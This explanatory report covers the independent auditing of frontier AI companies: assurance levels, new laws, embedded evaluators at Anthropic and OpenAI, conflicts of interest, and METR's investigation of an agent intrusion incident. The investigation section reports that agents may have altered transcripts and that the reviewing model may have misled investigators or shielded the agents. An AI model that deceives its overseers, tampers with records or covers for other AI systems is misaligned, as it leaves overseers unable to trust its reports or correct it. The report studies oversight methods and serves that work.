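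Government institutes sometimes had better access. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues still want private auditors to do most of the auditing, because they don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight, and because governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones. Some of Brundage's colleagues on the paper work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work under this plan. But the advice to the AI Office about salaries also suggests that the staffing problem is real.

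METR's May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report illustrates what a skilled outsider can add. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of how its own staff used them. METR (2026) found the survey too small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed the weak argument, and Anthropic might have used the same kind of survey for a more dangerous model.

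### Four levels of assurance

"An independent auditor found no problems" can mean that someone spent a week reading the company's slides or six months going through its records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much an auditor checked and how much it took on trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
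| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides, with conclusions mainly about one system | The best existing practice | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer of the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | Within reach | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, and more direct checks | Not yet feasible | Research and early pilots |
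| AAL-4 | Enough direct checks to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible | Research, then pilots |

In the Kestrel Mini example, an AAL-1 auditor might read the logs of the 60 break-in attempts and accept the developer's word that there were no others. An AAL-2 auditor might also interview the engineers and compare the logs with the computing records. An AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out both forged records and tests run on hidden machines.

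The levels measure confidence in the audit, not the safety of the company, so a thorough AAL-2 audit could conclude that a developer is reckless. The paper counts METR's earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. Even the best audits at that time therefore gave a company considerable opportunity to deceive its auditor.

Brundage and colleagues note that a correct audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each audit to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one stops being true.

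### Laws that call for outside checks

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits every year. Annual audits suit things that change slowly, such as who in the company can stop a release, but they suit models less well. If a developer releases a new version every two months, five of the year's six versions will come out between audits. Brundage and colleagues would therefore combine periodic audits with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and with automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

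Requiring audits does little if anyone can call themselves an auditor. California's legislature addressed this in SB 813, which it passed at the end of August 2026 and which then needed the governor's signature. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the bill requires a state agency to certify "independent verification organisations" by 1 January 2028. These organisations could test frontier models before release. Because the state would assess the verifiers and not the models, it would need fewer technical experts of its own, though still enough to recognise a bad verifier. When the Pentagon delegated the approval of security assessors, its auditors found that it had no process for checking for bad ones.

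The EU has appointed a scientific panel of 60 outside experts under the AI Act. The panel began work on 1 June 2026, and at least 80% of its members are from the EU and closely associated European countries. If the panel finds that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can issue a "qualified alert", which allows the Commission to use its investigative powers. A third of the members, or 20 people, can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

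The panel also works on qualifications for external evaluators. The EU's Code often requires such evaluators, and without agreed qualifications a developer can pick whichever one is easiest to satisfy. The panel's members depend on the Commission for access to a company's records. An expert who suspects a problem must persuade colleagues and then officials, and the problem could spread in the meantime.

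### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and the danger the model poses also depends on how well the company monitors it. Apollo Research was seeking work as an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, but the incident supports its argument.

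On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", as it had promised in September. It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require certain redactions to the team's reports but cannot veto them, according to Boero (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

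OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, but their tasks are narrower.

- Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
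- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work.

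| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and a workspace for METR | Selected models, records and staff, agreed for each assessment |
| Publication | METR publishes its own reports | Assessors publish their own reports, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require certain redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
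| Payment | Anthropic pays Accenture, another evaluator | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers its computing costs |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and its complete, unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator could ask for the same findings.

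Critics objected most to the limits on talking to employees. Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI has not approved in advance. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, though they can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

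The restriction has a legitimate purpose, since an employee can be mistaken or reveal a trade secret. But it also weakens the assessors' best source of information about anything the company hasn't written down. Cruise's staff, for example, knew about the dragging before state officials did.

Even with broad access, an assessor may be unable to publish much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It gives METR's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kinds are missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,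 and outsiders can't check whether another expert would have read it differently.

### How independent are they?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, while a bank can't remove its supervisor. METR also has few staff, and it discloses that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that rules for accountants would disqualify many of them.

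The point about authority is correct, and goodwill doesn't change it. The point about social ties is harder to weigh. METR published an unflattering review of Anthropic's survey, which is some evidence that its staff can criticise people they know. A stricter rule would also exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

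Financial ties create a plainer conflict of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic acknowledged when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a central fund would help. Mowshowitz also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly rejected the idea, but an assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might buy it.

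For decades, financial auditors have depended on the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues blame failures such as Enron partly on auditors that earned most of their income from a few large clients. AI auditors can hardly avoid the same dependence because there are so few frontier developers. Refusing payment reduces it, but assessors still need developers to invite them back.

### Six days at OpenAI

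METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident tested many of these arrangements at once. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August 2026, although they had planned to stay for only two days. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

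OpenAI agreed to seven questions, including one it had proposed, about which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and why. The investigators could not examine what a regulator would probably most want to know: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned repairs were adequate.

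The records covered about 1,200 agents, copies of a model working on separate tasks, that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. If the investigators had stopped after two days, they would have relied on less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually used.

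People could not have read all this. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 2 million, or about 1.5 million words, and a person reads 250 words a minute, the reading time would be

1,300 × 1,500,000 ÷ 250 = 7.8 million minutes,

or about 65 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts and pick out passages for them to check. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the credits for using the model, worth about $400,000.

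GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident. The Next Web observed that "the tool, the subject and the funder were the same company". The investigators were open about what followed from this. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, such as leaving out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and it often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out several things:

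- GPT-5.6 Sol may have lied or deliberately given them a misleading picture. They saw no specific case, but weren't confident that they would have detected one.
- Agents may have altered some of the transcripts or messages before OpenAI copied them.
- Their analysis probably still contained errors, given how much of it they had delegated.

The investigators also couldn't test the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity. To check for missing agents, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to trace each one to a transcript. This was a good method because it didn't depend on OpenAI's choice of records. But by the rule of three, even tracing all 100 would be consistent with up to 3% of messages coming from agents missing from the data.

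OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR said that the report mentioned every important redaction. METR also acknowledged that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their main findings. A legal duty to let investigators in would remove that pressure, since companies couldn't refuse.

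The findings about what the agents did are stronger than those about what they didn't do. A message in the records is good evidence that an agent sent it, but the model that read the records could have left out others in a way that protected the agents. To check for omissions, future investigators could plant known passages in some of the transcripts and count how many the model reports. They could also have another developer's model read a sample. A company unwilling to send its secrets to a rival could run a freely downloadable model on its own machines.

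### Where the criteria come from

Even without a technical standard, an auditor can check whether a company's statements are true. It can also check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic's survey. But it needs another source of criteria to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors assess a company against its own safety policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. At present, AI companies largely set all three standards themselves. Each company writes its own policies, California's law mostly requires it to write and follow them, and best practice is what the leading companies do.

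The argument for letting auditors develop the criteria is that they can learn from seeing inside several companies. They can compare the companies' methods, notice when one tests something the others have ignored, and update their criteria within weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has picked. OpenAI gave a similar reason for starting its pilots without a standard, telling NPR that they should help establish best practices. The FDA's De Novo process works in much the same way.

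The objection is that auditors will end up certifying whatever companies already do. An auditor that depends on a company for access has little reason to set a criterion the company would fail, and a company that can choose its auditor will avoid one that sets such criteria. Best practice may also be poor, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues found, and an auditor that used it as a benchmark would give the highest score to a developer that merely copied it. AI auditors also lack the FDA's power to keep a product off the market.

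Brundage and colleagues warn against letting audits become a "checkbox exercise". They propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American financial auditors. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This division of labour is sensible if the government also decides how much risk is acceptable. Auditors know more than officials about how to test a model for hacking ability, but they have no special claim to decide what chance of catastrophe to accept.

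Until such a body exists, a regulator that receives an audit can ask which criteria the auditor used, who wrote them, and whether the auditor set them before seeing the results. It can also ask which companies have failed to meet them, because if none has, the criteria probably describe what the industry was already doing.
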